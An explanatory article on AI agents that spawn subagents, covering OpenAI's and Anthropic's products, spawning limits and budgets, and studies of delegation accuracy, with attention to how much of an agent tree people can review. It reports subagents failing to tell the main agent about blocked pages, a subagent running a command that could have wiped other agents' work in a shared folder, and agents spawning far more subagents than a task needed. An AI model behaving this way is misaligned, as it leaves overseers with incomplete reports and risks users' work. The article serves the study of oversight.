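# AI agents that start other agents: how one instruction multiplies into many outputs, and who can review and answer for them

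## How one instruction becomes a tree of agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions, chooses a tool such as a web search or a command that edits a file, reads the result, and continues until it judges the task done. One of its tools may start another agent. The first agent then writes instructions for the new one, waits for the result, and uses it in its own answer. If the new agent has the same tool, it can start more agents.

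By 2026, the ability of one agent to start others was an ordinary feature of programming tools. In March, the software developer Willison (2026) listed seven products whose makers documented it, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a documentation page from November, describes a more elaborate form in which named agents split a task, coordinate on a shared message board and have a verifier check their work. In all of these, a person can type one instruction and receive one answer while agents carry out many smaller tasks in between, each with its own instructions. Anyone who relies on that answer or signs for it has reason to ask how much of the work behind it a person could read and who wrote the instructions that produced it.

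The main agent receives the person's instruction and returns the final answer. OpenAI also calls it the root agent or the coordinator. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts, and to spawn a subagent is to start it and give it a task. The delegation message is the text an agent writes to set that task. The main agent, its subagents, their subagents and so on make up the agent tree. A subagent's depth is the number of delegation steps between it and the main agent.

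A model's context is the text available to it when it acts, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of the tools it has used. Makers measure context, and bill for use, in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Each subagent normally has its own context, which is much of the reason for using one. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page for Codex users, explains that a long session becomes less reliable as test logs, error reports and exploratory notes bury the useful information. Subagents keep that material in their own contexts and return summaries. The drawback is that the main agent works from the summaries and never has most of the underlying material in its context.

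### One request, step by step

OpenAI sells the same arrangement to software developers through its Responses API, which lets a company's own program send requests to OpenAI's models. The feature, called Multi-agent, was still in beta in November 2026. OpenAI's introductory example is a code review. A developer's program submits a pull request (a proposed change to shared code, which someone must accept, or "merge", before it takes effect) and asks for three agents: one to check correctness, one to check security, and one to look for missing tests. The main agent is to reconcile their findings and return one prioritized list.

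OpenAI's systems first add a standing instruction that the developer cannot edit or remove. It names the main agent "/root", describes it as the primary member of a team, and states that it can spawn subagents, which can spawn more. The developer may add a further message to make spawning more or less likely. OpenAI offers two examples. One forbids subagents unless the user explicitly asks for them, and the other invites the model to use them whenever parallel work would materially improve speed or quality. With the second, the model decides whether to delegate, and the user may never learn that it did. A sample in *Agents API*, OpenAI's guide to a related product, likewise lets the model delegate "when useful".

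The main agent then spawns its subagents. Each spawn call contains a short task name, the delegation message, and a setting for how much of the main agent's context the subagent receives. In the code review, the person has named three jobs in a few words each, and the main agent must turn them into workable tasks by deciding what counts as a security problem, which files matter, and what a finding should look like. OpenAI's servers carry out the call. The developer's program takes no part in this and receives a record of the call, in which OpenAI has encrypted the message.

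Every subagent is told, in a standing instruction much like the main agent's, that it can spawn subagents and that all agents in the team are equally capable and have the same tools. In OpenAI's example tree, the main agent has spawned a "researcher" and a "reviewer", and the reviewer has spawned a "tester" at depth 2.

Every agent in the tree can use any tool the developer attaches to the request. If one of those tools changes a customer's record, a subagent three levels down can call it, and the developer's program must run the call and return the result just as it would for the main agent. Delegation in this interface therefore multiplies both the amount of text and the number of agents that can act.

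While the subagents work, the main agent can message them, give them more to do, interrupt them, list the whole tree with each agent's latest task, or wait. When a subagent finishes, it sends its final response to its parent, the agent that spawned it. The tester's findings therefore go to the reviewer, and the main agent sees only what the reviewer passes on. The main agent reads its own subagents' responses, settles any conflicts and writes the final answer.

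What the user sees after that depends on the developer's program. In the code-review sample, the program goes through everything that came back and returns only the text that the main agent marked as its final answer. A longer sample in the same guide shows the main agent's text to the user and writes the subagents' text to a separate log, labelled by agent. Developers can therefore keep the subagents' output, but the quickest way to build a working product discards it.

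### What limits the tree

The only numerical limit Multi-agent places on the tree is on concurrency, meaning how many subagents may work at the same time. The default is 3, which counts subagents at every depth but not the main agent. Developers can raise it, and OpenAI sets no fixed upper bound. There is also no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of subagents a run may create. The July 2026 version of the guide, OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, gave the same figures, so they did not change as the service added newer models. Developers cannot use the "max_tool_calls" setting to limit the tree, because it does not work when Multi-agent is on.

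OpenAI was more cautious with Codex, its coding agent. In January 2026 it cut the maximum number of subagents to six to limit fan-out, in which one agent starts many others, according to a release note in NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.91.0*. In June, the Codex settings page, which shares the title OpenAI's *Subagents* with the explanatory page, listed a default limit of six open agent threads (running subagent sessions). The default maximum depth was 1, so the main agent could spawn subagents but they could not spawn their own. OpenAI advised users to keep the depth at 1 unless they specifically needed more, because a broadly worded instruction to delegate could otherwise lead to repeated fan-out. It added that the cap on open threads would not remove the cost and unpredictability of deeper trees. The same risk exists in Multi-agent, where deeper trees need no special setting.

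By September 2026, the page no longer listed either Codex default. OpenAI had renamed the thread limit and no longer gave a number for it; if the user leaves the setting blank, Codex sets the value. The list of settings had no entry for depth. Someone setting up Codex in December 2026 would need to check the installed version to know whether the defaults are still six threads and a depth of one.

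The rule about who decides to delegate had also loosened. In June, Codex spawned subagents only when the user explicitly asked, but by September it also did so when a project's instruction file called for it. In ChatGPT Work, a hosted product with the same kind of subagents, the highest setting ("Ultra") let the model delegate on its own initiative. A change to Codex's spawning tool seems to be part of the background. Users in a July 2026 forum thread, *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, reported that Codex had switched to a second version of the tool for two of the GPT-5.6 models. According to one user, the new version took only a task name, a message and a context setting, which are also the three items in a Multi-agent spawn call.

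OpenAI's third product of this kind is the Agents API. *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced it on September 10 as a way to run agents in the cloud on the Codex harness, the software that manages the model's tools and context. The default concurrency limit is six. Subagents inherit the developer's configured connections to outside services, including the credentials, and work on the same files as the main agent. A developer can inspect each subagent's saved history afterwards, but the live record of events does not include a full transcript of the messages between agents.

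| Product | Subagents at once, by default | Maximum depth | Maximum in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent, November 2026 | 3 | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Codex, June 2026 | 6 | 1 | None stated |
| Codex, September 2026 | Codex picks a value | No setting listed | None stated |
| Agents API, October 2026 | 6 | None stated | None stated |

### The arithmetic of delegation

Suppose that every agent, starting with the main agent, spawns *b* subagents, and that this continues down to depth *d*, where it stops. There are *b* subagents at depth 1, *b*² at depth 2, and so on, which makes

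*b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*

subagents in total. For *b* greater than 1 the sum equals *b*(*b*^*d* − 1)/(*b* − 1). The table works this out for *b* = 5. It assumes that each subagent writes a report of 1,500 words and that a person reads 240 words a minute.

| Depth of tree | Subagents at the lowest level | Subagents in total | Words in their reports | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7,500 | 31 minutes |
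| 2 | 25 | 30 | 45,000 | 3 hours |
| 3 | 125 | 155 | 232,500 | 16 hours |
| 4 | 625 | 780 | 1,170,000 | 81 hours |

The final answer might be 800 words long in every row. A person can read that in a little over three minutes, but can't tell from its length whether the tree had five subagents or 780.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism rather than typical use. OpenAI recommends subagents for independent, clearly bounded tasks and a single agent when each step depends on the previous one. A developer who follows that advice will often get a tree with one level and a handful of subagents. But the table undercounts the output of the trees it describes, because it includes only the finished reports. The searches, drafts, code and tool results that went into them would add a good deal more, and every token costs money.

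The main agent also reads only a small part of this. In the tree of depth 3, it receives five reports totaling 7,500 words. The other 225,000 words go to agents further down, which condense them before reporting up. If a person asks the main agent whether a claim from the lowest level is sound, it can rely on at best a summary of a summary, unless it sends an agent back to check.

A concurrency limit slows the tree's growth but doesn't reduce its final size, because another subagent can start whenever one finishes. If each subagent in the depth-3 tree needs ten minutes, the three levels could finish in half an hour with no limit. With Multi-agent's default of three at a time, the 155 subagents need at least 517 minutes, or more than eight and a half hours, and a limit of six halves that. The delay may still be useful because it gives a person time to notice a runaway job and stop it. But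 three subagents that each write 1,500 words in ten minutes still produce 450 words a minute together, nearly twice as fast as the reader in the example can read.

A limit on depth instead controls which agents can start others. At depth 1, only the main agent can start subagents, so their number can grow by addition but can't multiply. A main agent in the June version of Codex could still have started a hundred subagents, a few at a time, but it would have had to write all hundred delegation messages itself.

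Real trees are uneven, and some agents spawn nothing. Let *m* be the average number of new subagents per agent, and suppose it is the same at every depth. The expected number of subagents at depth *k* is then *m*^*k*. If *m* is below 1, the expected total over all depths is *m*/(1 − *m*), or one subagent when *m* is 0.5, nine when it is 0.9 and 99 when it is 0.99. At *m* = 1, each level is expected to be as large as the last, so the expected total grows without limit as levels are added. Above 1, the expected size of each level also increases with depth.

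If agents keep spawning an average of one or more agents each, the tree has no built-in end, and a concurrency limit does not give it one. An individual tree may stop by chance, if every agent at some level spawns nothing. In practice the average should also fall with depth, as tasks become too small to be worth splitting, and a budget or deadline may end the run first. But these depend on the model's judgement or on limits in the customer's account.

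### Volume and authorship

A large tree has a volume problem, because it produces more output than anyone will read, and an authorship problem, because no person wrote most of its instructions. The two are easy to confuse because they occur together. The tree of depth 3 has 156 instructions, including the one at the top, which is the only one the person wrote. The main agent, which had the person's words in its context, wrote five. The remaining 150 came from agents that were working from a delegation message, and the person's wording reached those agents only if some agent above had quoted it or passed its context down.

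An experimental Codex feature can produce many outputs while leaving little doubt about who wrote the instructions. A user supplies a spreadsheet and a task template, and Codex starts one subagent for each row, filling in the template from the columns. A thousand-row spreadsheet yields a thousand reports. Perhaps nobody will read them all, but the user can write the template and can know what each subagent was asked to do. The subagents must answer in a fixed format, and Codex marks any row whose subagent fails to report, so a simple program can do part of the checking.

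The reverse case needs only one subagent. Suppose a manager asks for a list of suppliers that meet two conditions, and the main agent includes only one of them in its delegation message. The subagent's report takes about six minutes to read and may be entirely accurate. A careful reader could check each supplier against the sources and still miss the mistake, because it is in the delegation message.

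The two problems therefore need different remedies. An organisation can deal with volume by using fewer agents, running automatic tests, or reading a sample. Reading one in ten of the 155 reports would take about an hour and forty minutes instead of sixteen hours, and would give a fair idea of how carefully the subagents had done the tasks they were given. To find out whether those were the tasks the person wanted, the reader would also need to read the delegation messages.

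## Anthropic's Research feature: how many subagents a question gets

Research, a feature of Anthropic's Claude assistant, answers long questions by searching the web and a user's connected documents. While building it, Anthropic's engineers ran into both problems, too many subagents and badly written delegation messages. They described the work in June 2025 in *How we built our multi-agent research system*.

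When a user submits a question, the main agent (Anthropic calls it the lead agent) plans the search and saves the plan outside its context, because the system cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents and gives each one part of the question. Each subagent searches, reads the results, adjusts its next search and sends its findings back. The main agent reads these and either starts more subagents or writes its report. A separate agent then attaches sources to the report's claims. The design doesn't fix the number of subagents, so the main agent decides how many to start for each question.

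### Fifty subagents for a simple question

Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Some agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, or distracted one another with updates. If 50 subagents each returned the 1,500-word report assumed earlier, the main agent would receive about 100,000 tokens, enough to fill half its context.

The engineers put this down to the model's poor sense of how much effort a question deserves. A person asked for a company's founding year knows that one search will probably do, but nothing in the early prompt gave the main agent a comparable guide. The engineers therefore added one:

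| Kind of question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 subagents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | No figure given |

A comparison can therefore use anywhere from 20 to 60 tool calls. Anthropic also published sample prompts with slightly different numbers. According to notes on them by jc-aiwiki, a third-party wiki, the main agent should use one subagent for a simple query, two or three for a standard one, and five to ten for the most complex. It should never create more than 20 "unless strictly necessary". But Willison quotes a passage that requires the main agent to start several subagents in parallel, typically three, unless the query is straightforward. The number of subagents thus depends heavily on how the main agent classifies the question.

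The engineers also had to fix the main agent's delegation messages. At first they let it write short ones, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one run, a subagent investigated the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The main agent in that version had to wait for a whole set of subagents to finish and could not correct one partway through, so a vague message could waste a full search.

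To remedy this, Anthropic had every delegation message state an objective, an output format, the tools and sources to use, and the boundaries of the task. Teaching slides from UT Austin give a programming example in which the objective is to find out why a schedule PDF is out of date. The subagent must return the cause, the lines of code that prove it, and one minimal fix, without editing any files. It may search two named folders and must stop after 12 minutes or once it has one cause that a test could disprove. A person reading that message could tell fairly quickly whether it matched what they wanted, which is hard to do with an instruction like "be thorough".

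Anthropic wrote that the effort rules help prevent the system from putting too much effort into simple queries, but it did not publish how often this happened before or after it added them. The engineers' early test set had about 20 queries, enough to notice a large improvement but too few to measure an occasional failure. An error that affects one query in twenty would not appear in a set that size about 36% of the time.

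### What the extra tokens paid for

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the main agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic gave neither score, so the rise could have been from 40% to 76%, for example, or from 10% to 19%. The engineers said the team suited questions such as naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, where each company can be looked up separately. The single agent searched the companies one by one and failed to find the answer to this one.

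In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A multi-agent system used about fifteen times as many as a chat, which works out to nearly four times as many as a single agent.

That makes the 90.2% hard to interpret. Anthropic did not say that it held the number of tokens equal, and in its own analysis of BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. The engineers concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. Part of the gain may therefore come from reading more, which one agent could also do until its context filled up.

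Later studies have tested this more directly, though the accounts here are secondhand. Floyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* describes a 2026 study of Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models in which a single agent matched or beat several agents on multi-step reasoning when both had the same number of tokens. tianpan.co's *When the Generalist Beats the Specialists* (2026) describes another, which found that extra agents add little or do harm once one agent reaches about 45% accuracy on a task. The first study tested reasoning in which each step depends on the last, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for a search that can be split into separate lookups for a hundred companies.

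Anthropic also reported that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries, compared with its own earlier system, which searched one step at a time. This figure combines the effects of having the main agent start three to five subagents at once and having each subagent use at least three tools at once. A single agent can also use several tools at once, so the figure does not measure how much time the subagents saved.

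### From many agents back to one

By early 2026 Anthropic was advising most developers to try a single agent first. Its *Building multi-agent systems*, which gu-log (2026) dates to January, reports that several agents use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on an equivalent task. The extra tokens are used to give each agent its own copy of the background, send messages between agents, and summarize results for handoff. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic had also seen teams spend months on elaborate designs and then get equivalent results from one agent with a better prompt.

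It was also more cautious about speed. Parallel subagents finish sooner than the same subagents would in sequence, but the team often takes longer than one agent because it does much more computing. Anthropic named thoroughness as the main benefit. Its follow-up post, *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), added that unless the developer arranges for subagents to run in parallel, they run one after another, which incurs the full token cost with no gain in speed.

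An Anthropic engineer demonstrated the newer advice at the company's 2026 developer conference in London, according to notes by jc-aiwiki. The sample agent managed a retailer's stock with a 400-line prompt and twelve tools, three of which were subagents for forecasting, writing reports and placing orders. The engineer kept a subagent only if the job needed many agents working in parallel or a context separate from the main agent's. The forecaster needed a separate context because the conversation with a customer might distort a forecast. The engineer folded the other two subagents back into the main agent.

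The agent's score on a set of 12 test tasks rose from 62% to 92%, and it used fewer tokens. Removing two subagents can explain only some of the gain, because the engineer had also cut the prompt to 15 lines, moved the business rules into separate files, and let the agent write code instead of reading whole spreadsheets. Anthropic describes the session as one in which participants run the tests again after every change. A developer who does this can remove a subagent and restore it if the score falls. Old results are a poor guide. In the demonstration, the engineer had assumed the starting score was 83%, but running the tests again showed it was 62%.

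Stronger models are one reason for the advice, since a main agent that can handle more by itself has less to delegate. Yet stronger models also seem to delegate better. Sayed Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, ran six models on tasks in which an agent had to spawn one or more subagents and merge their results:

| Model | Task completion with subagents |
|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 | 0.86 |
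| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.70 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.58 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.42 |

A panel of language models scored each result against criteria that people had checked beforehand. Sayed Ali and colleagues disclose that they work for Writer, which sells both the harness they tested and Palmyra X6, the model with the top score. The study has only 22 tasks across nine kinds of work, so each delegation score probably rests on a handful of tasks. The gap between 0.86 and 0.85 therefore means nothing, though the gap between 0.85 and 0.42 is large enough to take more seriously. The researchers conclude that developers should switch delegation off for weaker models.

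The scores measure whether the finished task met the criteria, not whether subagents helped. Writer's older software could not delegate, so the study has no comparison with the same model doing the same tasks alone. Sonnet 4.6 might have scored 0.85 or 0.60 without subagents. The study's headline 38% reduction in tokens came from replacing the whole harness, including how it stores and shortens the conversation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of delegation.

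### Duplicated reading and status checks

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes in detail where the overhead arose in one session. Garg, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, was using Claude Code to restructure part of a program. The main agent had started four subagents. Three finished in about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, and because they ran in parallel, they took about 12 minutes in total instead of 25. The fourth was still running when Garg stopped to find out why the session had become so hard to follow.

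Two of the subagents had different tasks in the same area of the code. Each had to learn the same structure and testing conventions before starting, so they duplicated much of the reading. Garg took this as a sign that the main agent had split the work too finely. A single subagent with both tasks would have had to learn the background only once.

The status checks were a more surprising use of tokens. The main agent suggested checking on the other agents, and Garg agreed. The tool returned a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, instead of a short update. The transcript went into the main agent's context, which defeated the purpose of giving the subagent a separate one. The same thing happened at a second check.

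Garg saw the transcripts arrive and had the running times, but he had no token count for each step. The claim that the status checks used more tokens than the duplicated reading came from the main agent, which he had asked to criticize its own decisions, and he treats it as a hypothesis. He also calls his broader view, that subagents are most valuable for protecting the main agent's context, a belief rather than a measurement.

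He treats the token cost of a transcript as a one-time charge and the clutter in the context as lasting, but the cost recurs too. Sayed Ali and colleagues explain that an agent normally resubmits its whole conversation at every step, although providers charge only about a tenth of the usual price for text they have recently processed. Suppose a transcript has 30,000 tokens and the main agent takes 20 more steps. At that discount, resending the transcript adds the cost of 60,000 new tokens, twice the cost of first loading it.

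Garg also noticed a risk unrelated to tokens. One subagent ran a command that temporarily set aside all unsaved changes in the shared folder while others were still writing there. Nothing broke, but the command, though reasonable for an agent working alone, could have removed another agent's work while it was still in progress.

Garg's remedy was a few lines in the instruction file that Claude Code loads at the start of each session. Under these instructions, the main agent should prefer two to four subagents at a time, consider merging tasks that share files before starting five or more, and not fetch a transcript to answer a simple question about progress. Garg had tried these numbers only with Claude Sonnet 5 and warns against treating them as universal.

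In a later session he found that subagents received the coding guidance he had given the main agent only if the main agent passed it on. He considered requiring his approval before each subagent started, but decided against it because he expected to start approving requests without reading them. Instead, he had the main agent state which guidance each subagent needs, and required his approval only for large batches and when it was unclear which subagent owned a file.

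### When a team costs less

The multipliers count tokens, and the price of a token depends on the model. *Coordinator pattern* (Abrams, 2026), an example from Anthropic's developer guides, uses this to make a team cheaper than one agent. Claude Fable 5 plans the work and writes the answer, while subagents running Claude Sonnet 5, which then cost a fifth as much per token, do all the reading. The task was to find the entrance fee and reservation rules for each of the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States, using the parks' official pages.

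The single Fable 5 agent cost about 2.5 times as much as the team and took about three times as long. Both read roughly the same amount, so the team saved money by using a cheaper model and saved time by working in parallel. But Abrams had told the single agent to check every fact in two independent places and then audit its own answer. Without those instructions, it read one source per fact and cost less than the team. Whether the team is cheaper therefore depends on how much checking the user wants. Abrams also found that dividing the work into more, narrower tasks raised the cost, because every subagent has a fixed starting cost.

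The answer in the published run was wrong, even though official pages supported all twenty of its facts. It listed Kings Canyon among the ten largest parks instead of Great Smoky Mountains. The main agent had drawn up the list from memory before delegating, and it didn't assign any subagent to check it. The single agent made the same mistake, so delegation didn't cause it. With a team, though, the main agent passes the mistake on in its delegation messages, as in the earlier example of the supplier list.

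Subagents are most useful when a job has many independent parts, each part requires a lot of reading, and the main agent needs to keep little of it. In a small example from Anthropic, a customer-service agent needs to know the status of an order, and a subagent can read more than 2,000 tokens of order history and return the 50 to 100 that matter. Subagents also help by covering more material when missing an item would have serious consequences. Speed alone is a weaker reason to use them, since Anthropic found that teams of agents often take longer overall. They are least suited to closely connected work, such as planning, writing and testing one feature, because each subagent has to learn what the others already know and some of that information gets lost.

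### Limits in the prompt and limits in software

Anthropic's effort rules and Garg's standing instructions are both requests to a model. Unlike a fixed number, they can vary with the task, allowing one subagent for a date and ten for a market study. But the model that receives the request also decides whether it applies. "Unless strictly necessary" leaves the main agent to judge what is necessary, and poor judgement about effort produced the 50 subagents.

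A program outside the model can enforce a limit regardless of that judgement. Sayed Ali and colleagues describe several such limits in Writer's harness: a maximum depth for delegation, at most 50 rounds of an agent's loop, and a stop when a model makes the same failing tool call three times. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends separate cutoffs for each cycle of the loop, each task and each day. It places them outside the prompt so that text designed to manipulate an agent cannot get the agent to bypass them. This is especially important for research agents because they read web pages that anyone could have written.

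Anthropic added a limit of this kind for agents that run on its servers. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, a developer can set a maximum cost in dollars when creating a session, and the main agent and all its subagents share that budget. The system checks the running total before each request to a model and pauses every agent once the total reaches the maximum. Requests already under way still finish, so the session can exceed the maximum by one request per agent, or 51 requests if a main agent and 50 subagents are all working.

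The cap covers the whole tree, however many subagents the main agent creates, so it guards against runaway spawning better than a concurrency limit does. It is optional, but a developer who creates a session without a budget cannot add one later. Docker's product has a similar feature, documented in *Budget*, which also has no limit by default. The main agent's prompt did not fix the number of subagents, so Abrams set a $10 cap for the parks question, well above the cost of a normal run.

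However, a budget can stop a thorough search as well as a wasteful one. In *Budgets*, another of Anthropic's developer guides, Avilla (2026) deliberately capped an agent's spending at ten cents, asked it for a report on a software market, and told it to keep researching until it was confident the report was complete. The system paused the agent at 12 cents, after 14 seconds and 11 tool calls. Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the agent continued from where it had stopped and finished at $1.83, about fifteen times the cost at the pause. When it was paused, the agent had not written any of the report, so a developer deciding whether to pay for more would have had only a list of searches to go on.

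## The "Lost in Delegation" study: what changes when a task is passed on

A spending cap limits how much work an agent tree does, but it doesn't keep the subagents on the right task. That depends on the delegation messages, which Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum examined in *Lost in Delegation* (November 2026). They gave the same questions to single agents and to main agents with subagents, then traced what happened to each question as it was passed to the subagents and to each answer as it was passed back. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy, and it often made answers about recent facts worse.

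### The experiment

Each of the 306 questions asked for several separate facts that an agent could look up on the web: the publication years of five books, the ages at which Nobel laureates received their prizes, the economic growth rates of four countries, or the launch years of four products. No fact depended on another, so a main agent could give each one to its own subagent. OpenAI recommends subagents for this kind of work.

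The researchers divided the questions by date. The older facts came from 2014 to 2021, before every model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data end). The newer facts came from 2025 and 2026, after the cutoffs. A model might be able to give the publication date of a 2016 novel from its training data, but it has to search for the date of a 2026 novel.

Four models took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. All date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. Each model answered the questions in four set-ups:

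- with no web access;
- as a single agent that searched the web itself;
- as a main agent that had to delegate every fact (forced delegation);
- as a main agent that could delegate a fact or answer from memory (optional delegation).

In the two delegated set-ups, the main agent could not search. Its subagents, which the researchers call executors, ran on the same model and started with a fresh context containing a standing instruction and the delegation message. The main agent received only their final answers.

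For a question about five books, the single agent could make 10 searches and open 15 pages. The main agent could call subagents 10 times, with two searches and three pages per call, so the team had up to twice the single agent's allowance. But the single agent could use its allowance more flexibly, making six searches for one obscure title, while a subagent had to stop after two.

### Accuracy on older and newer facts

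The score for a question is the share of its facts that the system got right. These are the averages across all models and subjects:

| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No web access | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

Single agents did almost as well on newer facts as on older ones, while both kinds of team scored about ten percentage points lower on the newer facts. Across the 32 combinations of model, subject and period, forced delegation scored below the single agent in 21, above it in 10 and the same in one. Optional delegation did slightly worse, partly because main agents answered 21% of the items from memory. In one case, gpt-oss gave the year of *The Room on Rue Amélie* from memory as 2021, but found the correct year, 2018, under forced delegation.

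The averages hide large differences between models. For newer books and growth rates, the scores were:

| Model | Books, single agent | Books, forced delegation | Growth rates, single agent | Growth rates, forced delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 81% | 68% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 60% | 89% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 62% | 77% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 65% | 39% | 44% |

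GPT-5's losses on these two subjects make up more than half of the average gap between forced delegation and a single agent on newer facts. Qwen, the weakest model, gained from forced delegation in six of eight comparisons. There were only 20 questions about newer books and 30 about newer growth rates, so a five-point difference could easily be chance. But GPT-5's fall from 89% to 35% is far too large to be chance.

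The questions were also short. Looking up four or five facts takes up little of a model's context, so the main benefit of subagents had little chance to appear. The study leaves open whether a team would do better on a much longer list, such as Anthropic's search for board members.

### Details the user never gave

Main agents often added details when they turned the user's question into delegation messages. When required to delegate, GPT-5 named the medium (such as book, film or song) in as many as 98% of its messages about older books. The researchers had told main agents to make each task self-contained, which may have encouraged these additions.

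For older books, the additions were usually right and could help. When a main agent named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, the subagent found the correct book. The main agents had no knowledge of newer books and often substituted something familiar. GPT-5 had to find the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but it asked its subagent about the Lord Huron song of the same name. The subagent correctly gave the song's release year, 2015.

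A subagent may not correct such a mistake even when it finds the right information. GPT-5 described *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, as a "film or short film". The subagent's search results pointed to the novel three times, but the subagent guessed 1913. The main agent then put that year in its final answer.

### A failed page that nobody reports

Websites often refuse automated visitors. An agent working alone sees the refusal and can try another source. When a subagent is refused, the main agent learns of it only if the subagent reports it.

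For one question about a growth rate, the main agent told a subagent to get the figure from the World Bank's website. The site's policy on robots blocked access to the page, and the subagent did not report this. The main agent kept sending requests that met the same block.

The researchers tried telling subagents to report every page they couldn't access, along with its address. On questions about newer growth rates, GPT-5's score under forced delegation rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it scored as a single agent. The score for gpt-oss fell from 73% to 64%. Changes of this size on 30 questions are weak evidence, but unreported failures are unlikely to explain most of GPT-5's loss if reporting them recovers so little of it.

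### Doubts about a correct answer

Main agents also rejected or questioned subagents' answers. A subagent running gpt-oss correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The main agent put the year at 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong."

This was rare. Main agents openly challenged about 3% of all answers and no more than 0.3% of correct ones, so most of the answers they challenged were wrong.

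More often, they sent the same task out again without giving a reason. They did this with 6.6% of answers about older facts and 8.6% of those about newer facts. The rates for correct answers alone were nearly the same, at 6.4% and 8.8%. A second opinion can be worth the extra work, but main agents seem to have repeated tasks about as often whether or not the first answer was right.

### Failures that single agents share

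Several of these problems also appear when one agent does all the work:

| What the researchers measured | Single agent | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up searches that repeated the previous search | 7% | 11% |
| Page visits that the website refused | 13% | 17–20% |
| Facts answered correctly despite a refused page | 73% | 52–54% |
| GPT-5 naming the right medium, when it named one for a newer book | 63% | 4–6% |

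Stojanovska and colleagues conclude that repeated searches and unsupported details are not inherent to delegation, but a single agent is more likely to recover from a bad assumption because the user's question and the search results stay in the same context. The loss of failure reports, by contrast, comes directly from dividing the work between contexts. The figures for refused pages don't prove that this loss caused the lower accuracy, since the set-ups may have been refused pages while looking for different facts.

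A main agent that received each subagent's full transcript would miss less, but the transcripts would clutter its context, as they did in Garg's session. Instructions take up less context, but they worked poorly here. Telling agents not to repeat a search reduced repetition slightly in Qwen, from 19.4% to 17.7%, but GPT-5's rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. A ban on adding details would also rule out useful ones, such as the author of *Sebring*.

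### MS-Eval: newer models and longer tasks

In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models from mid-2026 on 166 longer office tasks, such as reading five research papers and then producing a spreadsheet and a slide presentation. For each task, they wrote a reference plan covering whether to use subagents, for which jobs and in what order. They judged that the main agent should delegate in 89 tasks and work alone in the other 77.

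The benchmark's instructions for delegation messages are much the same as Anthropic's, but add the reasons for the task and the criteria for accepting the result. The plan for the five-paper task is stricter and requires each subagent to receive the exact title and identifier of its paper, because "paper row 3" alone would mean nothing to an agent that can't see the list.

The delegation score measures which jobs the main agent delegated, not how it worded the messages. Another language model labels each subagent's job by function, such as searching for papers or building a spreadsheet, and a program matches these labels with the plan. Precision, *P*, is the share of delegated jobs that appear in the plan. Recall, *R*, is the share of planned jobs that the main agent delegated. The match score combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A main agent that asked for the right spreadsheet but left out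 one of the user's conditions would still get full credit for delegating that job. The omission would count against the agent only if it made the finished task fail.

Ding and colleagues then multiply the match score by an average of three comparisons with a single agent: success, number of steps and cost. Each comparison gives 50% when the team and the single agent do equally well. A main agent that followed every plan perfectly and gained nothing by it would therefore get an overall score of 50%. No model reached half of that:

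| Model | Did not delegate when it should have | Delegated when it should not have | Match with plan | Overall score | Change in success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 51.1% | 24.6% | +4.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 47.6% | 22.7% | +10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 20.8% | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 34.1% | 17.9% | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 37.0% | 16.9% | +1.2 |
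| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 41.0% | 15.6% | −21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.4% | 13.2% | −4.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 15.5% | 6.3% | +3.6 |

The last column compares each model with itself working as a single agent on all 166 tasks. This comparison is more informative than the ranking because the models ran at different levels of reasoning effort (medium for GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and all used a harness built by Kimi's maker.

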